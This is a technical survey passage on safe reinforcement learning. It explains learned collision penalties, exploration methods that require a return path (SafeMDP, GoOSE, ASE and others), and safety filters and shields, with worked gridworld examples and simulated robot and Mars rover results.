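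The deterministic version works here but not in the chain-walk because of the goal reward. Once the agent has learned to reach the goal, V_MAX is close to 1 and the penalty is about −1.1 or lower. A ten-step route to the goal earns about 0 in total, which is better than entering the lava.

### Tests with a simulated robot

The main experiment uses Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from OpenAI. In its PointGoal1 task, a robot has to drive to a goal on a flat surface without touching hazards. It senses nearby objects with a simulated lidar and controls its direction and forward speed. The robot earns reward for moving towards the goal and for reaching it, after which the goal moves. Nangue Tasse and colleagues changed the task so that any collision ends the episode with a reward of −1, and called this version PointGoal1-Hard. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps.

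They compared four learners, all with neural networks of the same size, over ten runs each.

| Learner | How it treats collisions |
|---|---|
| TRPO | as an ordinary reward of −1 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and adjusts the weight until the expected cost meets a limit |
| CPO | looks at each update for a policy that improves reward and is predicted to meet the cost limit |
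| TRPO-Minmax | replaces the −1 with the learned penalty |

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) improves a policy while limiting how much each update can change the agent's behaviour. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) adds a cost limit to the same procedure.

TRPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO all earned high rewards but kept colliding with hazards. Their episodes were short, which is consistent with a robot that drives quickly towards the goal and often hits something. TRPO-Minmax had far fewer collisions and much longer episodes. It earned less reward, partly because the reward for moving towards the goal favours direct routes. The paper plots these results but gives no table of final collision rates. It reports ten runs, but the instructions for the accompanying code, *rosarl* by geraudnt, list three random seeds for the paper's experiments.

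Both constrained methods had a cost limit of 0, which Nangue Tasse and colleagues found to work best. They also tried 25, the usual limit in Safety Gym, but it has no effect in the harder task, because a collision ends the episode and so an episode's cost never exceeds 1. With a limit of 0, the weight in TRPO-Lagrangian keeps rising as long as there are collisions. Its results after a fixed amount of training therefore depend partly on how fast the weight rises, whereas TRPO-Minmax can apply a harsh penalty as soon as its value estimates spread out.

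The comparison omits an obvious baseline, plain TRPO with a larger fixed penalty such as −10 or −100. The TRPO agent in the experiment received only −1 for a collision. The experiment shows that a harsher penalty can work better than these two constrained methods, but not that the difference between the highest and lowest values is a better penalty than a constant picked after a few trials.

Other researchers have also found that constrained methods have trouble at very low accident rates. *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports that existing model-free methods often either fail to get violations near zero or become too cautious to do the task. At each update, its algorithm combines the directions that improve reward and cost, securing a fixed share of the achievable cost reduction and using what is left for reward. In *Embedding Safety into RL*, Milosevic and colleagues (2025) changed the trust region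 so that it contains only policies that meet the constraint. In their experiments, this reduced violations while rewards stayed competitive.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also built a task called Pillar, in which the robot must get around a single large hazard. They ran it five times at each of three slip probabilities, 0, 0.25 and 0.5. The slips barely changed the failure rate or the reward, which suggests the method tolerates noise when the layout is simple. In the original PointGoal1 task, where collisions don't end the episode and the theory doesn't apply, TRPO-Minmax was still the safest of the four methods but struggled to earn reward.

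The thesis extends the comparison to three more tasks in which a robot pushes a box or presses buttons and a collision ends the episode. It also adds another constrained method, Sauté-TRPO, and runs the competing methods on Pillar with varying noise.

### The simpler version of 2026

The algorithm later became the main subject of a journal article, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026). The article presents the difference between the lowest and highest state values as a penalty that the agent can learn along with its task. The abstract does not mention termination diameter or controllability, and it gives no theorem about optimal policies. It supports the method with experiments in continuous control and with its convenience, since it changes only the agent's rewards and adds nothing to tune. This fits the evidence better than an argument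 from diameter and controllability would, because the algorithm is only loosely connected to the formula.

A learner can also put safety first without a penalty. In *Safety-Polarized and Prioritized Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues describe MaxSafe, which first minimises the probability of an unsafe outcome and then maximises reward among the safest policies. Their version of Q-learning learns a mask for each state that excludes all but the safest actions. In the pit example, a correct mask would rule out climbing because 0.10 is more than 0.09, regardless of the nine extra steps. Under this objective, the size of the gap doesn't matter, but a learner still needs many trials to detect a gap of one percentage point.

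### The agent has to have accidents first

The agent receives the penalty only when it enters an unsafe state. In the lava gridworld, all value estimates start at 0, so before its first accident the agent has no reason to avoid the lava. One accident isn't enough to teach it to, because with a learning rate of 0.1, each fall moves the estimate for the fatal action only a tenth of the remaining distance to the penalty. It takes seven falls to get just over halfway. In PointGoal1-Hard, the plots show total collisions reaching the thousands during training.

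A designer who knows the range of rewards and an upper bound on the termination diameter could set the penalty before training, but the agent would still have to discover which actions lead to unsafe states, and how often. In *Safe-support Q-learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) make the same objection to most safe reinforcement learning methods, whether they use penalties or constraints, because the agent can still visit unsafe states while it trains. Their method learns from a policy that is assumed to stay within a safe set from the beginning, so someone has to supply that policy.

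After an accident in a simulator, the agent only has to be reset. In the original pit example, the agent never gets out after its first fall, so it can't use what it learned from the penalty.

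## Exploring only where the agent can return

An agent can avoid its first accident only if it can judge an action before trying it. One way is to check whether it could still get back afterwards. Moldovan and Abbeel point out that people do this when they learn something dangerous. A novice helicopter pilot at first flies low enough to land safely if the helicopter is switched off, and a skier stays out of valleys with no lift. To follow the same rule, an agent needs some prior knowledge about places it hasn't visited. The methods below differ mainly in the form of that knowledge, and the later ones can work without information about where actions lead.

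### The chance of getting home

Moldovan and Abbeel suppose that someone recalls the agent at a random time, with probability 1 − γ at each step. Until then the agent follows an outbound policy, and afterwards it follows a return policy. An outbound policy is δ-safe if some return policy then brings the agent back to its starting state with probability at least δ. (Here δ is a required chance of success. In the learning guarantees it is a tolerated chance of failure.)

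In the pit example, an agent that climbs once and then stays low has a 0.9 chance of getting home. Each further climb multiplies the chance by 0.9, so five climbs leave 0.59. With γ = 0.99, the recall comes after about 100 steps on average, and an agent that climbs at every opportunity gets home with probability 0.17. If the designer asks for δ = 0.8, one climb is acceptable and five are not. A list of permitted states and actions can't allow one climb and rule out five, because both policies use the same states and actions.

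The agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, so it has a belief, a probability distribution over their possible values. The chance of return is the average, weighted by that belief, of the chance of return under each possible set of transition probabilities.

The definition requires a single return policy for all the possible environments, rather than a separate one for each, because the agent may not know which environment it is in. Suppose one of two paths leads home and the other ends in a trap, and the agent has no idea which is which. A return policy exists in either case, but the agent can't tell which one to use, so its chance of getting home is 1/2.

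The other mistake is to average the transition probabilities first. Suppose the only way back is over a ledge that has a 0.8 probability of being low enough to climb. In the averaged model, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8, so an agent that keeps trying is sure to get home. But if the ledge is too high, every attempt fails, so the true chance of return is 0.8.

### Why the exact problem is hard, and a cautious substitute

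Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether δ-safe policies exist is NP-hard. Their proof encodes 3SAT, the standard hard problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list is satisfied, each with three alternatives, such as "x or not y or z".

The return path has one stage for each clause of the 3SAT formula. At each stage the agent must enter one of three squares, each labelled with one of the clause's literals, and it can leave the square only if that literal is true. The agent believes that each variable is true with probability 1/2. A return route has some chance of working if and only if it never needs a variable to be both true and false. Such a route exists if and only if all the clauses can be true at once, so even checking whether one simple outbound policy leaves any chance of return is as hard as 3SAT.

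Their algorithm replaces the true chance of return with a lower bound that is easy to compute. It uses the averaged transition probabilities after all, but subtracts a correction for uncertainty at every step. The correction for action a in state s is

σ(s, a) = Σ E[ min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a)) ], summing over next states s′,

where P is the uncertain transition probability and p is its average. The chance of getting home is always between 0 and 1, so errors in the transition probabilities can't reduce it by more than this amount per step. The algorithm then repeats three steps.

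1. Solve an ordinary MDP for the best return policy, with a reward of 1 for arriving home and the correction σ on the way. This gives a lower bound on the chance of return from each state.
2. Find the outbound policy that learns the most, subject to the lower bound on its own chance of return being at least δ. This is a constrained MDP, which linear programming can solve.
3. Take one action, update the belief, and start again with the current state as home.

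For the ledge, σ is −2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = −0.32, and the lower bound on the chance of return is 0.6. The true chance is 0.8, so the method puts the chance of failure at 0.4, twice the true value of 0.2. Moldovan and Abbeel found the same factor of two in their grid experiments. This error can only make the agent too cautious.

The third step weakens the guarantee over a long run, because the allowed risk resets each time the agent plans. With δ = 0.9, an agent that has survived a climb and come back down may climb again and again. Even at δ = 0.98, after a hundred moves that each take the full allowed risk, the agent has a 13% chance of still being able to return.

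### Exploring more by taking fewer risks

In the first experiment, every square of a grid has a random height from 1 to 5. The agent can go down any drop but climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of the squares around it. An ordinary explorer heads for whatever it hasn't seen, drops into a hollow and gets stuck. On random grids of up to 40 by 40 squares, the safety constraint increased the share of the map the agent explored.

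The second experiment simulated a rover on a real area of Mars, 2 km by 1 km, with heights from orbital images. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5. Moldovan and Abbeel measured how much the rover's uncertainty about the terrain, expressed as entropy, fell over 15,000 steps.

| Safety level δ | Fall in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| no constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 s |
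| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater. It also got stuck with a 0.98 constraint on the averaged model without the correction, which performed as badly as no constraint. However, δ = 1 was impossible to meet, and the rover learned far more at 0.70 than at 0.98. These results are for one map, but they show that an explorer can lose more by getting stuck than by exploring cautiously.

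Planning takes 5.9 seconds per step, so 15,000 steps take about a day. The method also does not guarantee that the agent will eventually explore everything it safely could.

### Growing a safe region from a seed

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, obtained such a guarantee by assuming more about the environment. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, is given the single, certain outcome of every action, but not which states are safe. Each state s has a safety value q(s), which must not fall below a threshold h, and the agent can take noisy measurements of q(s). For example, a rover is given that "north" leads to the next square to the north, but not how steep the slope is.

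The agent starts in a seed set of states it knows to be safe. It judges other states by assuming that the safety value is smooth, meaning that the values of two states differ by at most L times the distance d between them. If one state's value is well above the threshold, the values of its close neighbours must therefore be above the threshold too.

Let S be the current safe region and ε the accuracy with which the agent can learn q. Three operators describe how S can grow.

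- Certify: R_safe(S) = S ∪ { s : some s′ in S has q(s′) − ε − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h }.
- Reach: R_reach(S) = S ∪ { s : some action leads from a state in S to s }.
- Return: R_ret(X, S) = S ∪ { s in X : some action leads from s to a state in S }.

Reach and return each look one step ahead. Applying the return operator over and over gives R̄_ret(X, S), the set of states from which the agent can get back to S without leaving X. The agent may add a state only if it passes all three tests:

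R(S) = R_safe(S) ∩ R_reach(S) ∩ R̄_ret(R_safe(S), S).

A grid of seven squares illustrates the operators. The numbers are safety values, with h = 0, L = 1, ε = 0.1 and distance measured in squares.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | a: 1.2 | b: 1.2 | c: 0.6 | d: −0.3 |
| Bottom row | e: 0.5 | f: 1.2 | g: 0.3 | wall |

The agent can step between neighbouring squares in both directions, with two exceptions. It can drop from a to e but can't climb back up, and g is a hole that it can enter from c or f but never leave. The seed is a.

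| Round | Certified squares | Safe region afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, e | a, b |
| 2 | a, b, c, e, f | a, b, c, e, f |
| 3 | a, b, c, e, f, g | a, b, c, e, f |

In round 1, the value at a certifies both neighbours, b and e. The agent adds b but leaves e for later, because the only way out of e is through f, which it hasn't certified yet. In round 2, the value at b certifies c and f. The agent can now return safely from e through f to b, so c, e and f all join the region. In round 3, the value at f certifies g, but the agent leaves g out because it can't return from there, even though g itself is safe. Square d is unsafe, and nothing certifies it because the value at c is too low.

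The real algorithm has to estimate q. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts each state's safety value from nearby measurements and gives each prediction an uncertainty interval. The lower end of the interval replaces q(s′) − ε in the certify operator. The agent looks for expanders, which are safe states where a measurement at the upper end of the interval would certify at least one new state. It travels to the expander with the widest interval by the shortest safe route, takes a measurement and recomputes the region. It stops when no expander has an interval wider than ε.

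### What SafeMDP guarantees

The theorem has four assumptions. The safety value is L-Lipschitz, meaning it satisfies the limit L above. Its roughness, measured by a norm that depends on the Gaussian process, has a known bound B. The measurement noise is bounded and has mean zero. The seed is safe, and the agent can travel between any two of its states without leaving it.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters a state below the threshold in the whole run. After at most t* measurements, its region also contains every state that repeated use of R can add at accuracy ε, and no state that repeated use of R couldn't add at perfect accuracy. In the seven-square grid these two limits coincide, so the agent would find exactly a, b, c, e and f. The number t* is the smallest t for which

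t / (β_t · I_t) ≥ C · N / ε²,

where N is the number of states in the perfect-accuracy region, I_t is the most information that t measurements can give about q, and C depends on the noise. The factor β_t = 2B + 300·I_t·log³(t/δ) sets the width of the intervals, which extend √β_t standard deviations either side of the prediction.

These intervals are too wide to use. With 525 measurements and δ = 0.05, they extend almost 500 standard deviations each way even if I_t is only 1. Turchetta and colleagues fixed β_t at 2 in their experiments, which gives intervals of about 1.4 standard deviations each way. They chose this value to protect the agent at each step, as Moldovan and Abbeel do, so the theorem doesn't cover these experiments.

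The experiments again simulated a rover on Mars, now on 1-metre squares in an area of 120 by 70 metres, with a hill that the rover couldn't climb and a crater that it couldn't leave. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 measurements and attempted no unsafe slope. Without the return test, the rover soon reached a state from which no move was safe. With the return test but no safety value, it drove into the crater, because its model of movement treated Mars as flat, which implied that it could return from every square. A version that ignored expanders was safe but explored only a small part of the area. Turchetta and colleagues had to tune the Gaussian process to get both safety and good coverage.

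### Exploring no more than the task needs

SafeMDP maps the whole safe region and ignores reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) introduced SNO-MDP, which first expands the safe region in the same way and then looks for reward inside it, optimistically assuming that each state's reward is as high as the data allow. The reward has to be smooth too, because the agent predicts it with a second Gaussian process.

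Mapping the entire region can waste a lot of time, so they also proposed a test for stopping early. The agent assumes that every state that might still be safe is safe and gives the highest plausible reward, while the states it has already certified give the lowest. If the best plan stays among the certified states even under these assumptions, further expansion can't help, and the agent moves on to collecting reward.

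On a Mars map of 40 by 30 squares, SNO-MDP with early stopping collected 78% of the reward of an agent that knew everything in advance. Without early stopping it collected 49%, and SafeMDP collected 34%. A variant that weighs each uncertain state by its probability of being safe reached 81%, but its reward is not guaranteed to be near-optimal. None of the methods took an unsafe action.

Wachi and Sui bound the number of steps, while SafeMDP's theorem bounds the number of measurements. Their bound therefore includes a diameter, since the agent may have to cross the environment to take its next measurement. They define this diameter using a single policy for all pairs of states, whereas D allows a different policy for each pair. Read literally, their diameter is infinite even for three rooms in a row, because an agent that always leaves the middle room by the same door never enters the room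 behind the other door. The argument seems to need D computed over the safe region alone, which can be larger than D for the whole environment because the agent can't take shortcuts through unsafe states.

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) achieved the same saving with a different method in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*. Their method, GoOSE, is an add-on for a learner that does not account for safety. The learner suggests a state to visit. If GoOSE can already certify the state as safe, the learner visits it. Otherwise, GoOSE takes measurements relevant to that state until it can certify it or rule it out. If it rules the state out, the learner has to suggest another.

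GoOSE also expands the region as far as the current data allow before taking the next measurement. If each state in a chain of m states has a safety value high enough to certify the next, SafeMDP certifies the chain in m − 1 rounds and GoOSE in one. GoOSE has the same worst-case bound on measurements as SafeMDP, since a learner could suggest states that require mapping everything.

In 64 test scenarios from 16 sites on Mars, a simulated rover had to find a safe path between two points. GoOSE needed 30% as many measurements as SafeMDP to find a first path. It also used 38% as much computing time per measurement and travelled 13% as much. An earlier reward-driven method travelled only 0.7% as much as SafeMDP, but it took five times SafeMDP's computing time and isn't guaranteed to find a path when one exists.

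### When the agent doesn't know where actions lead

All the methods built on SafeMDP assume that the agent knows where each action leads. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) drops both this assumption and the safety value. It defines a state as safe exactly when the agent can get from it back to the seed set. The agent needs to know only limits on how far apart the resulting states can be when it takes the same action from nearby states, or similar actions from the same state.

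In one test environment, a robot jumps along a line, and mud beyond position 3 shortens its jumps until, from position 9 outwards, it can't move. The limits are 3 for a difference in position and 1 for a difference in jump strength. Suppose the robot has jumped with strength 2 from position 4 and landed at 5.67. If it jumps with the same strength from 4.2, it must land within 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 of that point, between 5.07 and 6.27. Every past jump gives a range like this, and the true landing point lies in all of them. The robot makes a jump only if every point in the overlap is in its safe set.

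If the limits are right, this guarantee holds with certainty, not just with high probability. Choosing where to explore was harder. A robot that always picked the jump expected to add most to the safe set did well at first, but in a second, hilly environment it got stuck near one edge, staying within a strip 0.1 wide from about the 220th action to the end of a 2,000-action run. Choosing the action that most reduced overall uncertainty per step of travel worked better in both environments, although no method covered the full safe set of the hilly one in 600 actions.

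The overlap argument depends on each action having one fixed result. If the same jump can land in different places by chance, a past landing is much weaker evidence of where the next one will land.

### Practising somewhere safer

*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2021) handles moves that are both unknown and random. Its example is a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground before crossing between two towers. The agent receives a list of analogies, each linking two state-action pairs and matching their possible outcomes. For each analogy, a number Δ limits how much the outcome probabilities can differ. If the practice rope behaves exactly like the real one, Δ is 0.

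The algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE), is given the rewards, and a negative reward marks a dangerous action. The difficulty is that danger can be delayed, as when an agent loses its balance but is not harmed until it falls. ASE therefore works with closed sets of state-action pairs, in which every possible outcome of an action in the set leads to a state where the agent can take another action in the set. It starts from a closed, communicating seed set that contains no dangerous actions.

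1. Estimate the transition probabilities of each state-action pair, with a confidence interval. A pair can also borrow the interval of an analogous pair, widened by Δ.
2. Enlarge the safe set. The candidates are harmless pairs with narrow enough intervals. Keep those that the agent can reach from the safe set and return from, and discard any with a possible outcome that would leave the agent without a safe action. Repeat until nothing changes.
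3. Compute an optimistic policy for collecting reward. If everything the policy might do is in the safe set, follow it.
4. Otherwise, find where the policy would leave the safe set, and practise safe actions analogous to the uncertain ones there or on the way back.
5. If no safe action could provide the missing information, treat that exit as unsafe and plan again.

Step 2 requires identifying every possible outcome of an action, including rare ones. ASE must therefore be given a lower bound τ on the probability of every possible transition, the same information that makes reachability goals learnable. It rules out an unseen outcome once the interval for that outcome's probability lies entirely below τ.

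With 20 states, τ = 0.1, a failure probability of 0.001 per interval and a perfect analogy, an action needs about 17,000 practice attempts before its interval is narrow enough. Much of that number is due to the kind of interval used. If every possible outcome has probability at least 0.1, 66 attempts without seeing a particular outcome are enough to rule it out with 99.9% confidence.

In the pit example, the agent would learn on a practice slope with a soft landing that one climb in ten ends in a fall. Because the agent could not return from the pit, ASE would never have it climb the real slope. If the real slope were safe, the agent could learn this through practice and then go to the ridge without having risked anything.

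### What ASE guarantees

With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never takes a dangerous action, however long the run. It also acts nearly as well as the best policy that uses only safe state-action pairs with a safe way back to the seed, except on a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem. Roderick and colleagues stress that the guarantee must cover the whole run, not just each step separately.

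The bound is very loose and wasn't meant to be tight. With 20 states, 10 actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05, τ = 0.1 and safe trips of about 50 steps, it allows roughly 6 × 10¹⁷ poor steps, ignoring constants.

The theorem needs two further assumptions. The more demanding one is that, whenever the safe set could grow, there is a route back from the new territory on which every action has a close enough analogue in the current set, with Δ at most τ/4. The walker must be able to learn on the practice rope how to turn round and return, as well as how to cross. Without this assumption the agent would still be safe, but it could get stuck with a poor policy because it had nowhere left to practise.

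The other assumption is that the agent can travel between any two states of a communicating set in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the problem. This bound plays the role of the diameter, since the agent has to go back and forth between where it practises and where it uses what it learned. Travel times become exponential when setbacks outweigh progress, as in the chain of 20 states where each failure sends the agent back to the start. Such tasks aren't especially contrived, although Roderick and colleagues argue that only contrived environments violate the assumption. Their example, a random walk with equal chances of stepping forward and back, doesn't violate it, because such a walk covers n squares in on the order of n² steps.

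"Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies" tests ASE in a grid of five islands surrounded by dangerous squares, and in a simple platform game where a bad jump dooms the agent some time before it lands. It compares ASE with three learners that use the same analogies but ignore safety.

| Learner | Unsafe states entered, islands | Unsafe states entered, platform game |
|---|---|---|
| ASE | 0 | 0 |
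| MBIE, an optimistic learner similar to UCRL2 | 85 | 83 |
| R-Max, which explores everything | 5,016 | 542 |
| ε-greedy, which sometimes acts at random | 915 | 768 |

The figures for the unsafe learners are averages. Versions of R-Max and ε-greedy restricted to ASE's safe set also had no accidents, but they took many more poor actions than ASE before settling on a good policy. ASE took fewer because step 4 limits its exploration to what the optimistic policy needs.

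### What the designer has to supply

| Method | Where actions lead | What links tried and untried actions | Other prior knowledge | What the safety guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moldovan and Abbeel | a belief over the possibilities | correlations within the belief | none | each plan separately |
| SafeMDP | known, no randomness | a smooth safety value, with known limits | safe, connected seed set | whole run, with high probability |
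| SNO-MDP | known, no randomness | as SafeMDP, plus a smooth reward | as SafeMDP | whole run, with high probability |
| GoOSE | known, no randomness | as SafeMDP | as SafeMDP, plus a goal or a learner that makes suggestions | whole run, with high probability |
| Bıyık and colleagues | unknown, no randomness | smooth moves, with known limits | seed set with known routes inside it | whole run, with certainty |
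| ASE | unknown and random | analogies, with known limits on their error | safe communicating seed set, rewards, smallest transition probability | whole run, with high probability |

In every row, the agent's safety in new places depends on an assumption about similarity that it can't check safely. In the seven-square grid, for example, suppose c is a crevasse with a safety value of −1. An agent that still assumes L = 1 certifies c from its measurement at b and walks in. Assuming a larger L would prevent this, but at L = 1.2 the agent can't certify any neighbour of a, so it never leaves its starting square. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that L is hard to estimate in practice, and in their GoOSE experiments they certified states directly from the Gaussian process's intervals instead. The test then doesn't use L, but the agent's safety still depends on the Gaussian process correctly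 modelling how quickly the terrain can change.

Other forms of prior knowledge may be easier to supply. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), for example, starts from prior policies. Krause co-wrote both the SafeMDP paper and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026).

Judging safety by whether the agent can return rules out good irreversible changes along with bad ones, and better prior knowledge would not change this. In the version of Heaven or Hell where the agent can wait at the start, even an agent that knew which action led to the high-reward state would stay where it was, because it could never return from that state.

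## Computing the safe set and filtering every action

If the designer already knows where every action can lead, an agent can be safe without being able to go back, as long as it can avoid unsafe states forever. In Heaven or Hell, a designer who marks the low-reward state as unsafe can let the agent move to the high-reward state, even though that move is irreversible. The safe set consists of the states from which some policy is sure to avoid every unsafe state. Once the designer has computed this set, a safety filter can check each action before the agent takes it. The filter keeps the agent safe, but it can also prevent the agent from reaching some safe states.

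### Removing states until nothing changes

The calculation starts with W₀, the set of all states that aren't unsafe. Each round keeps a state only if at least one action there is sure to lead to a state in the current set:

W_{i+1} = { s in W_i : some action a has P(W_i | s, a) = 1 }.

The calculation stops when a round removes nothing. It uses only which transitions are possible, not their probabilities.

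Every round except the last removes at least one state. If there is at least one unsafe state, W₀ has at most S − 1 states, so there are at most S rounds, including the last. If there are no unsafe states, the first round removes nothing.

The states that remain are exactly the safe set. Each has an action that is sure to keep the agent among them, and a policy that always takes such an action never enters an unsafe state. Conversely, if round i removes a state, every action there has some chance of leading to an unsafe state or to one that an earlier round removed. This chance is at least p, the smallest non-zero transition probability in the MDP. The same argument applies at the next state, and after at most i such moves the agent is in an unsafe state. Every policy that starts from the removed state therefore enters an unsafe state within i steps with probability at least p^i.

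### Harmless but doomed

The calculation can also remove states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car that is heading towards a cliff and has to slow down long before the edge.

Suppose the car can change its speed by at most 1 at each step and then moves a number of squares equal to its new speed. It goes over the edge when its distance from the edge falls to 0 or below.

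| Distance | Speed | If the car brakes | Removed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | it moves 1 square and goes over | round 1 |
| 3 | 3 | distance 1, speed 2 | round 2 |
| 6 | 4 | distance 3, speed 3 | round 3 |
| 7 | 4 | distance 4, speed 3 | never |

A car six squares from the edge at speed 4 is still on solid ground, but no action can keep it from going over. At the same speed one square further back, it can stop just in time.

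In a random environment, the calculation also removes any state from which even the best policy has a tiny chance of an accident, such as one in a million. If some very unlikely sequence of events can always break the system, which Moldovan and Abbeel think is usual, the safe set is empty and a filter has no action to allow.

### Safe but out of reach

In the pit example, the calculation starts with home, field and ridge.

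| State | Action | Possible next states | Sure to stay in the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| home | go out | field | yes |
| field | go back | home | yes |
| field | climb | ridge, pit | no |
| ridge | descend | field | yes |

Each state has at least one safe action, so the first round removes nothing and all three states are in the safe set. But the only safe action in the field is to go back. If a filter replaces "climb" with "go back", an agent that starts at home can only ever move between home and the field. The ridge is in the safe set because an agent that starts there can descend and stay safe, but no safe route leads to it from home.

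Filtering actions can change how an environment's states are connected. The pit example is multichain without a filter but weakly communicating with one, because home and field form a closed communicating part with a diameter of 1 and the agent leaves the ridge for good. TUCRL's regret bound therefore applies to the filtered environment, though not to the original. In this case the filter makes the environment easier to learn by making part of it unreachable.

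A filter can also make an environment less connected. With a ladder in the pit, the unfiltered environment has a finite diameter. The pit is still unsafe, so the filter blocks the climb, and the filtered environment has infinite diameter. In other cases a filter only makes the trip longer. If a safe ten-step path leads from the field to the ridge, a filtered agent needs 11 steps from home. If the ladder works one time in ten, an unfiltered agent that attempts the climb needs about 3.3 steps on average. Learning bounds have to use the filtered diameter.

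### Learning inside a filter

Some researchers have reported that filters hinder learning, and that an agent unaware of its filter may keep proposing actions that the filter overrides. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a good enough filter causes no lasting loss of reward compared with the best safe policy.

A safety-critical MDP is a discounted MDP with a set of unsafe states. The goal is to maximize expected discounted reward over policies that enter an unsafe state with probability zero. A perfect filter φ takes the current state s and the proposed action a, and returns an action φ(s, a) that is guaranteed to keep the agent in the safe set. If a is already safe, φ returns it unchanged.

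The filtered MDP treats the filter as part of the environment. Its states are those in the safe set, and taking action a has the effect and the reward of φ(s, a):

P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a)) and r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a)).

In the filtered pit example, both actions in the field lead home.

The theorem assumes that a perfect filter exists, that rewards are bounded, and that every training episode starts in the safe set. It has three parts.

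1. The agent stays in the safe set throughout training, whatever learning algorithm it uses.
2. Any algorithm that converges on ordinary discounted MDPs with bounded rewards also converges on the filtered MDP.
3. If a policy is within ε of the optimum in the filtered MDP, then the same policy, run through the same filter, is within ε of the best safe policy in the original.

The first part follows from the definition of the filter. The second holds because the filtered MDP is itself an ordinary discounted MDP with bounded rewards. For the third, consider the equation for the best achievable value in the filtered MDP:

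V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ·Σ P(s′ | s, φ(s, a))·V(s′) ].

As a ranges over all the actions, φ(s, a) ranges over exactly the safe ones. The maximum over all actions therefore equals the maximum over safe actions alone, which gives the equation for the safety-critical MDP. With γ below 1 this equation has only one solution, so the two problems have the same optimal value in every state. The learned policy also earns the same reward in the filtered MDP as in the original with the filter on.

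The second part needs a condition that Oh and colleagues mention in the full proof. If an algorithm must keep visiting every state to converge, the filtered MDP must allow this. In the filtered pit example, an agent that starts at home never visits the ridge, so it never learns the ridge's value. This does no harm unless the agent later starts there.

The filter also has to stay on after training. A filtered agent finds that choosing "climb" takes it home, just as going back does, so it may learn to choose "climb" every time. Without the filter, this policy leads to the pit.

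The third part compares only against safe policies. With γ = 0.9 and the rewards used earlier, starting from the field, climbing at every opportunity is worth about six times as much as the best safe policy. This difference doesn't count as a loss in the theorem, because the designer has ruled out any risk of falling.

### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with a simulated two-wheel-drive car. In the Goal task, the car has to reach a fixed goal without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it has to drive quickly along a circle without crossing the wall. The car senses its surroundings through 72 numbers in the Goal task and 40 in the Circle task.

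Both of the tested filters use a fallback policy trained to avoid accidents. One filter relies on a learned estimate of how safe the current state is. The other simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allows the action only if the car comes almost to a stop without an accident. Since a stationary car is safe, a successful simulation shows that the car still has a way to stay safe.

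Over five runs of each task, with 100,000 steps for Goal and 150,000 for Circle, the simulation-based filter had no violations. The filter based on learned estimates had some, but fewer than either unfiltered method, CPO or the standard algorithm soft actor-critic (SAC). The filtered agents earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones. In the Circle task, the simulation-based filter also led to the fastest learning and the highest reward, probably because agents without it waste many attempts by driving fast near the wall and crashing.

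The counts cover only the training of the task policy. Oh and colleagues had already trained the fallback policy for two million steps, 13 to 20 times as long as the task policy. The result therefore shows that the car can learn a new task without accidents once a good filter exists, but the counts leave out any accidents that happened while the filter was being built.

### Who supplies the perfect filter?

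A perfect filter requires the exact safe set. The theorem takes this set as given, but finding it is the hardest part of the problem. The set depends on which transitions are possible. As with reachability goals, an agent can't be certain of this from samples alone, so the designer has to know or assume which transitions are possible.

Even with a complete model, the calculation is feasible only for small problems. For continuous states, Oh and colleagues say the exact method is limited to about six dimensions. A six-dimensional grid with 100 points per dimension has 10¹² cells. They therefore used neural networks to approximate the filter in their experiments.

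If the filter is too lax, the agent can have accidents. If it is too cautious but always leaves a safe action, the proof still holds for the smaller set of permitted actions, and the agent learns the best policy within that set. Suppose a safe ten-step path leads from the field to the ridge, but the filter wrongly blocks it. The agent then walks between home and the field and earns 0.05 per step. With the path, it could earn 1 every 11 steps, or about 0.09 per step. More training can't close this gap, because the filter always blocks the path.

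### Shields for finite models

Computer scientists who verify programs had developed a similar mechanism, the shield, which uses a finite model of the parts of the environment that matter for safety. Alshiekh and colleagues compute a shield by treating safety as a game in which the environment chooses the worst outcome of each action. The safe set consists of the states from which the agent can always win. A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it.

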